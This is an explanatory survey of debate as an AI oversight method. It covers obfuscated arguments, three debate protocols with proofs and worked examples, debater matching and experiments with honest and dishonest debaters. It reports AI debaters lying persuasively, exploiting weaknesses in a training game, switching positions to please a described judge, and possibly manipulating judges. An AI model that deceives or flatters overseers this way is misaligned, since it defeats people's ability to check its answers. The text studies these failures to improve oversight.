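The problem is clear in theory, but there is much less evidence about how often it would arise in practice. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can reliably build obfuscated arguments. The team had written several, looked them over, and concluded that someone could become good at writing them with practice. She did not think this should necessarily convince other people.

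When a commenter asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts, the answer was "Not systematically". Another physicist with the same ability might have found the flaws. The published examples also come from a single subject. The honest debaters might have done better with several independent lines of evidence than with one long chain of argument.

AI systems could be better or worse than people at building such arguments. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suspected that building them is often difficult, because the liar must spread the chance of error thinly over many claims. Doing so is easy with factoring, but a model that lied about the meaning of a foreign-language text might soon contradict itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still described ways of avoiding obfuscated arguments as an area of active research.

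Tests with language models have not settled the matter. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models, starting with the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B, under rules meant to prevent obfuscation. One model split a claim about a long passage into smaller claims, and the other estimated how likely each was to be true. Larger models judged the final claims. Guan and Hou report that the models exploited weaknesses in the estimates or settled into uninformative behaviour instead of learning to argue truthfully. They blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way the models learn, and say the models' small size does not fully explain the failure.

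This is a warning about training, but it is weak evidence about obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou assume that anyone with basic reading skills could answer the questions, so a capable debater should be able to find the flaw in a false argument about them. To test the objection directly, researchers would need to take false arguments on harder subjects and measure how often debaters as capable as those who wrote them can find the flaws.

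## Debate rules under which honesty wins with limited computing power

An obfuscated argument can win because ordinary rules require the honest debater to point to a flaw that it cannot find. Theorists have designed three protocols, or sets of debate rules, to deal with this. In all of them, Alice defends an answer and Bob looks for errors, but the protocols differ in how much Bob has to know about the flaw. Each protocol has been proved complete, meaning that a defender of a true claim can always win, and sound, meaning that a defender of a false claim can be beaten. Both proofs rely on conditions that limit the problems a protocol can handle.

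### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, first released in 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prevent obfuscation by making Alice write out her entire argument. They model a task as a list of instructions that takes *T* steps to carry out. Some steps require human judgment, which the debaters predict. As in the debates designed to limit the judge's reading, Alice writes down the result of every step, Bob points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, consulting people if it requires human judgment.

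Bob finds the error by redoing the work, so he never has to search for something like the factors of RSA-2048. His effort grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, little more than solving the problem directly would take. Extra computing power doesn't help Alice, because a wrong step is wrong however she chose it. The honest debater therefore wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, so the debaters don't have to be evenly matched. In their slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues present this as a proof that, as originally hoped, lying is harder than refuting a lie.

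The guarantee covers only problems whose solutions people could check in full given enough time. If the argument has a billion steps, both debaters have to work through all of them, even though the judge looks at only one.

Alice may also devise the instructions herself. If a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, she could propose a way of reviewing the studies, justify it and carry it out. Bob could attack any step. The guarantee then accounts for the effort of checking her plan, but not of finding it.

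People settle disputes only during training. Afterwards, Bob still checks Alice's work, and users rely on her answer if he raises no objection.

### When people would disagree about a step

Suppose Alice's review of the caffeine studies must leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. People may disagree about what counts as clear, so Alice states the share of people who would see such a flaw, say 75%. If Bob thinks this is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge asks a sample of people. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

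If Bob doesn't object, the debaters randomly draw the yes or no that the review needs to continue. Each picks a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.3. The study counts as flawed if the result is at most 0.75. As long as one debater picks at random, the result is random, so neither can rig it alone. This solves the problem of the 1,000 coin tosses, where Alice could report 900 heads and Bob had no false step to point to.

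Small errors in Alice's percentages could still add up over a long argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that if the probability of each human judgment changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than *K*δ, for some fixed number *K*. Averaging the answers of 1,000 people has a *K* of about 1. Asking whether an odd number of them said yes has a far larger *K*, because a single changed answer reverses the result.

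Under this condition, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises this to nearly 100%. The number of people the judge must ask doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it grows with *K*², and even when *K* is 1, the published rules have the judge collect about 20 million answers to the disputed question. The constants in the proof are generous, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues used different ones in a slightly different version that they checked with the proof-checking program Lean. But the rules also require the judge to detect differences of about 1 in 600, which would take a poll of hundreds of thousands of people.

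### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) takes a different approach. Alice, the prover, can again split her claim into parts without writing everything out. Bob, the estimator, now only has to say how likely each part is to be true, instead of finding the false part.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes.
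2. Alice splits the question into parts, and Bob estimates how likely each combination of answers to those parts is. This also gives a probability for each part alone.
3. Alice picks one part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. Alice splits that part in the same way, and they continue until a person can judge the part directly.

Alice earns rewards by correctly predicting Bob's errors. After each split, her reward depends on how Bob's earlier estimate for a claim differs from the estimate that his new probabilities imply. She gains if they differ in the direction she predicted and loses if they differ in the other direction. In the last round, a person's judgment replaces Bob's new estimate. Bob receives the opposite of Alice's reward.

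Suppose Alice says that a program works because all ten of its functions work. Both debaters know from a failed test that exactly one function is broken, but neither knows which. Under the older rules, Bob would have to guess which one. Under the newer rules, he gives the program a 0% chance of working and each function a 90% chance. These estimates are consistent because they all follow from one function being broken.

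Alice has to challenge one of the estimates. If she says 90% is too low for a function, she gains 0.1 when it works and loses 0.9 when it is broken. Nine of the ten functions work, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying 90% is too high also gains her 0 on average. To do better, she would need to know which function is broken. She doesn't, so obfuscation no longer helps her.

If she did know, she could pick the broken function, say that 90% was too high, and gain 0.9. But Bob can draw on what Alice knows by consulting copies of her while forming his estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, with limited extra computing power, he can produce estimates that Alice cannot distinguish from the truth on average.

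### Arguments that survive small errors

Bob can use the same estimates against a program that works. He gives the program a 0% chance of working and each function a 90% chance, although nothing is broken. An honest Alice can say that 90% is too low for any function and gain 0.1 for certain. But if the program has 1,000 functions, Bob can give each one 99.9%, and Alice can then gain only 0.001, even though Bob is completely wrong about the program.

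The proof of completeness therefore requires arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each correct answer to its parts with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. For a program that needs all of its *n* functions, ρ is *n*, because if one function chosen at random is broken, each function has only a 1 in *n* chance of being broken, but the program is certain to fail.

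The original 2025 proof was wrong. It defined stability using conditional probabilities, which describe how likely one part is to be true given the answers to others. Chen, Li and Xun found the error and repaired the proof by using each part's own probability of being wrong. They co-wrote the corrected version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues released in July 2026.

The developer chooses the limit ρ in advance. Rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so that catching Bob late makes up for whatever Alice lost earlier. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if Bob's estimate supports her answer. If the debate has *d* rounds of splitting and Alice can answer every part of a ρ-stable argument, she earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, however much computing power Bob has. When ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, this is 1/4,096.

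If Alice is right but has only an unstable argument, she may earn less than that. An unstable argument for a false answer doesn't help her either, because soundness doesn't depend on stability.

### A guarantee on average, against a Bob who adapts

For any strategy Alice might use, some Bob can hold her average reward to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) × 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

Here η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computing power. If Alice answers 80% of questions correctly, she earns at most 80% of the guaranteed honest reward, plus η. She can earn more by answering more questions correctly.

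This is an average over all the questions used in training, and lying may still be the better strategy on a particular question. But the average is more useful to a developer than win rates in ordinary self-play, because it falls below a known threshold if Alice often lies and Bob plays well.

Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so the guarantee concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium. Alice, the leader, commits to the strategy that does best for her once Bob, the follower, has chosen his best reply to it. This guarantee is weaker than one for a dominant strategy, which a player can choose without knowing anything about the opponent.

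Bob has to go second because the proof constructs him for a particular Alice. The construction starts with uniform guesses and repeatedly corrects them wherever Alice could tell them from the truth, until she no longer can. A different Alice would notice different errors and so require different corrections. Nobody can carry out this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof establishes that a good enough Bob exists, but he still has to be found through training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always faces a nearly best reply.

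Bob also needs more computing power than Alice. The bound on his computation contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat *q* as a small fixed number, but pooling evidence from many sources requires many parts.

Training must also come very close to equilibrium. Suppose ρ = 4, *d* = 5, and the developer wants Alice to be right on at least 95% of questions. The theorem then applies only if neither debater could gain more than about 0.0000024 by playing better, although a single round can be worth up to 1. Ordinary noise in training could easily hide a gain that small.

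### Picking a part at random

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol for the same class of problems in which Bob doesn't have to estimate anything. The debaters first agree on a rule for combining the answers to the parts, such as a majority vote. Each round then has three steps.

1. Alice splits her claim into parts and answers each one. Under the agreed rule, her answers must support her claim.
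2. Bob checks how sensitive the argument is to errors in the parts. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses at once.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one part at random, with probabilities that he calculates from the structure of the argument. Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.

After *d* rounds, a person judges the one claim that remains, and Alice wins if her answer matches that judgment.

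The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, which comes from the theory of how many questions an algorithm has to ask. Call a set *B* of parts a sensitive block if changing Alice's answers to all the parts in *B*, and no others, reverses the conclusion. Give each sensitive block a weight *w*(*B*) of at least 0. The fractional block sensitivity is the answer to this problem:

The aim is to maximise the sum of *w*(*B*) over all sensitive blocks, while ensuring that, for every part *i*, the weights of the blocks containing *i* add up to at most 1.

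This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Its answer is large when the conclusion can be reversed in many nearly separate ways, because a liar could be relying on any of them.

Every linear program has a companion, called its dual, and the two have the same optimal value. In this dual, Bob gives a weight *t*(*i*) of at least 0 to each part instead of each block:

The problem is to minimise the sum of *t*(*i*) over all parts, subject to the weights in every sensitive block adding up to at least 1.

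Bob then picks each part with a probability proportional to its weight.

In Li and colleagues' example of a majority vote among published papers, suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers support the claim. If the claim is false, she must have wrongly counted at least one-sixth of all the papers as support. That is at least a quarter of her list of supporting papers, since 1/6 ÷ 2/3 = 1/4. If Bob picks a paper from her list at random, he has at least a 1/4 chance of catching a lie, and the fractional block sensitivity is 4.

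When Alice counts 66 out of exactly 99 papers as support, a lie requires at least 17 errors. Bob therefore gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, so that any 17 of them have a total weight of 1. The weights add up to 66/17, or about 3.9. Other numbers work in the same way:

| Papers Alice counts as support | Errors needed to reverse the majority | Fractional block sensitivity | Bob's minimum chance of picking an error if the claim is false |
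|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

If the limit ρ is 4, Alice has to count at least 66 papers as support. If she says 50, Bob shows that the argument is too sensitive and she loses.

An argument passes this test exactly when it meets the stability condition for prover-estimator debate, provided Alice has answered its parts correctly. The two protocols therefore cover the same problems.

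### Why a lie is caught with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ

Suppose Alice is defending a false answer at the start of a round. If she answered all the parts correctly, the agreed rule would give the correct answer instead of hers. So some of her answers are wrong, and correcting exactly those would reverse the conclusion. The wrong answers therefore form a sensitive block, which means their weights *t*(*i*) add up to at least 1. The weights of all the parts add up to at most ρ, because otherwise Alice would already have lost.

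Bob therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ, and Alice starts the next round defending another falsehood. The chance that this happens in all *d* rounds is at least 1/ρ × 1/ρ × … × 1/ρ = ρ⁻ᵈ, in which case the judge rejects her last claim. Alice could also lose earlier by breaking a rule, which can only raise her total chance of losing.

With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, the bound is 1 in 1,024 per debate. If each claim splits into 99 parts, the full argument has 99⁵ end claims, or about 9.5 billion. A Bob who picks every part with equal probability would, in the worst case, have a 1 in 9.5 billion chance of reaching a false end claim.

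### What so small a margin means for training

If a developer rewards Alice with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, an honest Alice would get 1 every time. A lying Alice might lose only one debate in 1,024, for an average reward of about 0.999. Human mistakes can easily erase this difference. If people wrongly reject 1 in 500 of the claims that an honest Alice ends up defending, but make no such mistakes about a liar's true claims, lying earns a higher average reward.

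Repeating the debate about the same answer makes a lie easier to detect. About 3,070 repetitions are enough for a 95% chance of catching a liar at least once. But the theorem assumes that people never misjudge the claims that end the debates. If they wrongly reject even one true claim in 1,000, an honest Alice will also lose at least one of the 3,070 debates about 95% of the time. The developer would therefore have to compare the number of losses, which would average about three for an honest Alice and six for a liar at the worst-case rate.

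The training signal is much stronger when the evidence is overwhelming or the debate is short. If Alice has to say that all 99 papers support each claim, a lie that goes through five rounds loses about 1 debate in 30. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, it loses at least 1 in 64. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also stress ρᵈ for prover-estimator debate, because a developer has to run roughly that many debates before seeing any useful training signal.

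### Honesty as a dominant strategy

If Alice can answer all the parts of a sufficiently robust argument, she wins every debate by answering truthfully, whatever Bob does, so honesty is a dominant strategy for her. If her answer is false, Bob can catch her with probability close to 1 by following the sampling rule over enough debates, whatever she does.

For Bob, "dominant" has a slightly looser meaning, because he would do better to pick the false part than to pick at random if he knew which part it was. But unlike the estimator, he doesn't need to adapt to Alice, and the guarantee holds for every question rather than on average. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, although their paper contains no training experiments.

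The guarantee for Alice fails when only a fragile argument supports the truth. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support a claim, so the claim is true. If Alice says 50, she loses at once. If she says 66, the argument passes Bob's check, and she has a 24% chance of losing, which happens only if he picks one of the 16 papers she has misdescribed. She gives the right final answer but does better by exaggerating the evidence. The soundness theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only false final answers.

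Repeating the debate would expose the exaggeration, but it wouldn't help an honest Alice. A developer would have to leave such questions out or let Alice say that the evidence is too close to call.

### A critic who does not know what is wrong

Bob needs to understand how the parts support the conclusion and to solve the linear program. He doesn't need to know which of Alice's answers is false or understand the subject, so in the example he can choose a paper without having read any of them. With 99 papers, there could be an enormous number of sensitive blocks, but the solution is simple because every paper on Alice's list counts equally. A less regular argument could be harder to analyse.

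Equal skill therefore matters much less than in the original game. Bob's chance of catching Alice would be the same even if she knew far more than he did about every paper. An honest Alice has the harder job, since she has to answer 99 parts in each of five rounds, but those 495 answers are still far less work than writing out 9.5 billion claims.

Bob's part is so mechanical that the judge may not need a second AI system. *How to Avoid Debate* shows that a single system can sometimes convince a judge on its own. In one of its settings, the final answer must stay the same even if a small fraction ε of the human judgments change. The judge can then spot-check a number of judgments proportional to 1/ε. The version that needs the fewest checks protects only against a system with limited computing power. Li and colleagues point out that this approach requires a complete description of the computation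 at the start, whereas their protocol lets Alice split claims as the debate proceeds.

### A limit on what better rules can achieve

Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol could catch lies much more often if human judgment is a black box, meaning that the debaters and the judge can ask for human judgments but cannot inspect how people reach them.

The proof assumes the judge gets as much help as possible. Bob is honest and works with the judge, both can see Alice's whole tree of claims, and together they may ask people *m* questions. Suppose the argument has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ at every split, and no two end claims correspond to the same question. Then, however Bob and the judge choose their questions, there is a sensitive block of end claims that they have at most an *m*/ρᵈ chance of reaching. If people's judgments changed only on that block, Alice's answer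 would go from true to false, but the judge would usually see the same evidence.

To be right 95% of the time in both cases, Bob and the judge have to ask at least 0.9 × ρᵈ questions. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, this is 922 questions. The protocol takes 3,070 repetitions, so it is close to the best possible for any given argument. A developer who wants to check sensitive arguments with fewer questions has to drop one of the assumptions.

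One option is to use known structure in the judgments. *How to Avoid Debate* has a protocol in which the judge needs only one query, provided the source of the answers follows a certain kind of simple algebraic formula. A database can be converted into this form, but there is little reason to think that human judgment can. Li and colleagues also wonder whether a protocol could exploit Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Their own rules don't use this ability, so an even match might be more valuable under different rules.

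### How much the judge has to read

The lower bound counts both Bob's questions and the judge's. If debaters can find the flaw on their own, the judge needs very little information. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict when the honest debater plays perfectly.

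The formula log₂ *m* + 3, where *m* is the number of steps in the calculation, gives an upper limit on how many bits the judge needs to read. The lower limit comes from counting the places a judge could look. A judge who reads 19 bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, can reach at most 2¹⁹ − 1 different positions across all possible debates, or about 524,000. If the question has a million bits and every bit can affect the answer, some of them would never affect this judge's verdict, so the judge has to read at least 20. Allowing the judge to choose bits at random and err up to a third of the time lowers this limit by only about three bits.

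Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that this small amount of reading is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. If a judge could settle a debate by reading a polynomial number of statements, then a longer debate exists in which the judge reads only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. The converse holds too, so allowing longer debates doesn't let a judge who reads this little solve any further problems. (Strictly, the result concerns the class PSPACE/poly, in which the judge may also receive a hint that depends only on the question's length.)

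The debaters do all the extra work. For the five-round argument about papers, the judge would have to read roughly 40 bits, but Alice would have to write out all 9.5 billion end claims and Bob would have to know where the error was. Under the October 2026 protocol, Alice would answer about 1.5 million parts over 3,070 debates. Bob would not have to find the error, but people would have to judge 3,070 claims.

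## What it means for debaters to be well matched

Under the October 2026 protocol, a critic can catch a liar who knows far more than it does. Ordinary debate doesn't help the critic in this way, so Irving and colleagues rely on debaters of roughly equal strength, which they propose to get by having one model play both sides. But debaters can be equal in one respect and unequal in another, just as two chess players with the same rating are unevenly matched if one has an hour to play and the other has five minutes.

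| Respect | Are two copies of one model equal in it? |
|---|---|
| General ability | Yes |
| Computing time | Yes, if both get the same allowance |
| Information | Yes at the start, but either may work out something that the other doesn't |
| Skill at defending truths and at defending falsehoods | Not necessarily, if they argue for different answers |
| Speaking order | No, unless they speak simultaneously |
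| Attacking and defending | No, if the rules give them different jobs |

### What two copies share

Human debaters often differ in general ability. In the LessWrong discussion of Irving and colleagues' paper, one co-author noted that being cleverer or a smoother talker may outweigh the opponent's advantage from being honest. Using the same model on both sides should remove this difference, but the co-author did not consider that a large advantage over human debate, because in practice a model will argue some sides of a question better than others.

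Copies of a model also start with the same information, but one may later learn something the other doesn't know. One commenter considered two suppliers competing for a contract. If one makes an absurd claim about what its product contains, the other can't refute it, because it doesn't know how its rival makes things. AI debaters can acquire private information by spending equal computing time on different things. Suppose the question is whether a new bridge design is safe, and both debaters have an hour to prepare. Alice spends hers simulating the bridge in high winds, and Bob spends his reading accident reports. The simulated bridge collapses, but Alice says it held. Bob would need another hour to check by running the simulation himself, and by then the debate would be over.

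Some answers are easier to defend than others, whether or not they are true. Another commenter pointed out that a debate with few, short statements favours answers that can be justified briefly. If Alice proposes a well-designed program and Bob a faster but messier one, he can show the speed in a sentence, while she may need pages to explain the design. Debaters who expect this will write fast, messy programs. Irving replied that one could also call this a bias towards answers people can be confident of. He thought the important question was whether it makes the answers misleading or only less precise.

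Even when both debaters are copies of the same model, attacking and defending can require different amounts of skill. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. Making both debaters more capable could therefore favour either the attacker or the defender.

An attack on the judge is an extreme case. Irving and colleagues worry that a very capable Alice could use her statements to manipulate the judge into doing something dangerous. They would keep statements short so that manipulation takes many of them, and they expect Bob to win by exposing the attempt. A commenter objected that Bob must then know about the same human weakness, recognise that Alice is exploiting it and convince the judge before she succeeds. If Alice and Bob are copies of one model, both may know about the weakness, but Alice chooses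 when to exploit it, so Bob has to be ready all the time. The author who had doubted the benefit of using copies agreed that short statements help but do not solve the problem.

### Remedies for unequal roles

Three of Irving and colleagues' remedies deal with speaking order. If the debaters speak simultaneously, both have read the same statements before each turn, and neither gets the last word. But the game may be noisier or harder to learn, and neither debater can answer the other's closing statement. Holding the debate twice lets each debater speak first once and last once. This makes the contest fair overall, but the last word has as much effect as before in each debate, and the judge has twice as much to read. A points handicap corrects only for the average advantage of speaking first or last, so it will be too small for a question where speaking last helps a lot and too large for one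 where it doesn't help at all.

Their fourth remedy equalises what the debaters know about each other. Debaters otherwise see only each other's statements, so Irving and colleagues suggest giving each one access to the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it produces its output. Bob would receive Alice's activations from her earlier turns, and she would receive his. The training procedure would have to treat these numbers as fixed inputs, because otherwise Alice could learn to produce activations just to change what Bob does.

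Irving and colleagues expect access to an opponent's activations to make deliberate lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". In the bridge example, Bob could learn from Alice's activations that the simulated bridge collapsed, but the judge wouldn't see them, so Bob would still need an argument. Access would help even less against an obfuscated argument, because Alice doesn't know where its flaw is and Bob therefore can't learn it from her activations.

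Irving and colleagues also consider using a new pair of debaters for every turn, so that nobody has to defend an earlier speaker's lie or honest mistake. The judge would then have to pick the better statement at each turn, which can be much harder than picking an overall winner, as it is in Go.

When the case for a false answer is simpler than the case for the true one, none of these changes makes the true answer as easy to argue for.

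### A critic who chooses where to attack

Suppose Alice's answer is correct and rests on ten weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues propose that she state her confidence in each, so that Bob can attack a weak point only if she has overstated her confidence in it. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion objected that this still favours an equally able critic, because Alice has limited time and will get some of her estimates wrong. If she is honest and well calibrated, she will be overconfident about as often as underconfident. Bob can examine half of her points, spend twice as long on each, and attack the one she was most overconfident about.

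An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Alice spends six minutes on each of ten points, while Bob spends twelve minutes on each of five of them, so both use an hour. Suppose her errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Her average error over all ten points will typically be about 3 percentage points in either direction, but the largest overestimate among Bob's five will average about 12 percentage points. If his extra time lets him identify it, he can show that Alice overstated that point even though her case as a whole was about right.

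Stating her confidence therefore protects Alice from the complaint that a point is uncertain, but her opponent can still argue that she misjudged how uncertain it is. She could protect herself by lowering every estimate by 12 points, but then she might lose because her evidence would look much weaker than it is.

Bob is vulnerable in the same way if his answer rests on many estimates. So the objection is that an answer with one simple argument may beat an answer with many weak ones, whichever is true, and a liar benefits when the false answer has the simple argument.

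The commenter suggested that Alice could defend herself by showing that she had reasoned as well as she could in the time available. The judge would then need a standard for good reasoning under time pressure, or Alice would have to teach the judge one. One of the paper's authors was fairly optimistic that some mechanism could prevent this kind of selective criticism, and also suggested training models to predict how a debate about each smaller question would end. The judge could then consult a prediction for each of the ten points instead of hearing only about Alice's worst mistake.

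A simpler rule would be to ignore an overestimate unless correcting it changes the conclusion. This would protect Alice when her evidence is strong, but not when the case is close.

Prover-estimator debate reverses these roles. Bob states the probabilities, and Alice picks which one to challenge. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, so giving them equal amounts would put him at a disadvantage.

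### How much inequality the claim tolerates

The answer depends on how much honesty is worth compared with skill, and Elo ratings provide a common scale for the two. Chess organisations use these ratings to convert a difference in strength into an expected result. If *d* is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's chance of winning (leaving aside draws) is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Equal ratings give each player 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

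As an illustration, suppose that arguing for the truth against a lie is worth 100 points. This figure is invented, and so is the assumption that it stays the same whatever the debaters' skill. An honest debater then has these chances against a more skilful liar:

| Liar's lead in skill | Honest debater wins | Liar wins | Liar's chance if it became honest too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 36% | 50% |
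| 100 | 50% | 50% | 64% |
| 300 | 24% | 76% | 85% |

The honest debater is more likely to win only if the dishonest debater's lead in skill is smaller than the advantage of arguing for the truth. If honest debaters win 70% of the time at equal skill, that advantage is about 147 Elo points. If they win 90% of the time, it is about 382.

The last column is more encouraging about training. A liar with a 300-point lead already wins three debates in four, but it would win even more often by being honest. In this model, a skill gap makes individual verdicts unreliable without making dishonesty the better strategy. The gap does weaken the incentive to be honest, since switching to honesty raises a liar's win rate by 14 percentage points at equal skill and by 9 with a 300-point lead.

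This reassurance depends on truth being worth the same number of points however large the skill gap. Irving and colleagues worried that a much stronger debater may find lies its opponent cannot refute. In that case, the value of truth falls as the gap grows and may become negative. If truth were worth −50 points at a gap of 300, the stronger debater would win 88% of the time by lying and 85% by being honest.

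The handwritten-digit experiment by Irving and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much honesty and move order matter when both sides play equally well. With four pixels and a liar who didn't have to name a digit in advance, the honest player won 51.0% of games when moving first and 68.4% when moving second. On the Elo scale, honesty gave an advantage of about 71 points and moving second about 64, so move order mattered nearly as much as honesty. Moving second helps because a player can always ignore the opponent's last move, and so has at least as many options. When the liar had to name its digit in advance, the honest player won 83.8% of games moving first and 86.7% moving second, which raised the advantage from honesty to about 306 points and reduced the advantage from moving second to about 20. By this measure, the rule change let the honest player withstand a skill gap more than four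 times as large.

### Arguing for what one believes

Assigning sides can also make debaters unequal if a model argues better for answers it believes. In most experiments, the liar is the debater assigned an answer labelled false. But a model that believes that answer isn't lying, and may defend it as well as its opponent defends the truth. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines lying by what the debater believes. It uses moral dilemmas and other questions with no agreed right answer, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction.

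They asked GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 such questions, repeated each question, and then reworded it. They kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its position when the question was reworded. The models then debated one another before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the simultaneous debates, each model argued both sides of every question, and the judge read the speeches in both orders.

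The debaters' overall skill varied considerably. In simultaneous debates, o3 had a rating of 111, Claude 13, GPT-4o −35 and Gemini −88, and o3 beat Gemini 80% of the time. Their ratings differ by 199 points, about twice the advantage that the illustration above gives to truth. With that 100-point advantage, an honest Gemini would beat a lying o3 only 36% of the time.

All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed. Whether two models were well matched also depended on which side each argued, which a single rating for each model would not show. In debates where the models spoke in turn, Claude and o3 were almost equal when each argued for its own view, but Claude's rating fell much further than o3's when they argued against their beliefs.

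Carro and colleagues take the result as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The result could also come from the judge's opinions, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. In simultaneous debates, the judge's verdicts on a question agreed with one another 84.5% of the time on average, whichever models were arguing. If the judge shares most of the debaters' views, a model that argues for its own view is usually arguing for the judge's too.

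The models won more often when defending their beliefs, but apparently not because they argued better, which makes the judge's opinions a more plausible explanation. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments, though they are unsure whether this idea from human psychology applies to AI.

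The models did not always use the advantage of arguing for their own view. In the debates where a model could choose its side, Carro and colleagues first described a judge whose character suggested the opposite opinion. The models often switched to the described judge's side. Without a description they rarely abandoned their own view. (The real judge had instructions to be objective and did not play the character.)

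Speaking order also affected who won. When the models spoke in turn, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the 290 debates in every pairing except o3 against Gemini, five of the six.

### Gaps between the debaters and the judge

Research on debate between unequal systems often concerns the gap between the judge and the debaters, rather than a gap between the debaters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how well a weaker AI system can oversee a stronger one. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and the system it oversees. In their version of debate, the judge oversees the debaters. Each result is for one judge model and one debater model, so they did not test a strong debater against a weak one.

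Engels and colleagues used 13 models and 20 questions from each of four collections. The debaters argued for assigned sides over three rounds, and the judge could not see the article each question was based on. The researchers calculated two Elo ratings for each model, one as a judge and one as a debater. They compared these with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

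On TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, models with higher general ratings were better judges, but as debaters they were no better at making the judge choose wrongly. The pattern was similar on two other collections. On the fourth, BoolQ, general ability made little difference in either role. Engels and colleagues expected the debater ratings to stay flat because the debaters oppose each other. In the Elo illustration, if both debaters gain 100 points, the difference between them stays the same, and so does the honest side's chance of winning. This is mildly encouraging for debate between copies, because honesty's advantage did not shrink as the debaters improved. But the models spanned only 274 rating points, and all date from April 2025 or earlier.

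Engels and colleagues also estimated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a somewhat stronger one, which then oversaw a stronger one still. If the final system is 400 points above the first overseer, they estimate a 51.7% chance that debate succeeds at every step. That is barely better than guessing, since a judge who tosses a coin is right in half of all debates. It is also an extrapolation, because no two of the models tested were 400 points apart. The three other games in the study had success rates between 9.4% and 13.5%. Elasky and colleagues mention that debate had the highest rate, but debate is also the easiest to win by chance, since random play almost never wins the other games.

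*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* likewise uses one model, Claude Opus 4.5, for both debaters and varies only the judge. The judges include non-expert people and models as small as Gemma-3-4B.

Elasky and colleagues found that whether debate helps at all can depend on the critic's ability relative to the judge. In their experiment, one model played both the proposer and the critic. The proposer wrote and defended a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic improved this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five combinations of models and made no measurable difference in the other two.

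The proposer and critic were equally able in all five combinations. In the three that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a rule. In the two combinations that did not improve, the judges also checked solutions much less often once they had read a criticism, and tended to treat the critic's opinion as testimony instead of a claim to verify.

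## Experiments with one honest and one dishonest debater

Experiments with assigned sides measure honesty's advantage directly by giving one debater the true answer to a question and an equally able opponent a false one. The debaters are people or language models following instructions, and none are trained through debate, though researchers sometimes do a little selection among the arguments they produce.

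### Measures of success

Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the true answer. When the judge chooses between two answers, each defended by one debater, judge accuracy is also the honest debater's win rate, the most direct measure of whether debate rewards honesty.

Many experimenters instead report how much debate improves on the judge's unaided accuracy. This gain shows whether debate helped the judge, but it can be low when honest debaters' win rate is high, or the reverse. If a judge is right 95% of the time without debate and debate changes nothing, the gain is zero even though honest debaters win 95% of the time. Raising accuracy from 30% to 45% is a large gain, but dishonest debaters still win 55% of the time.

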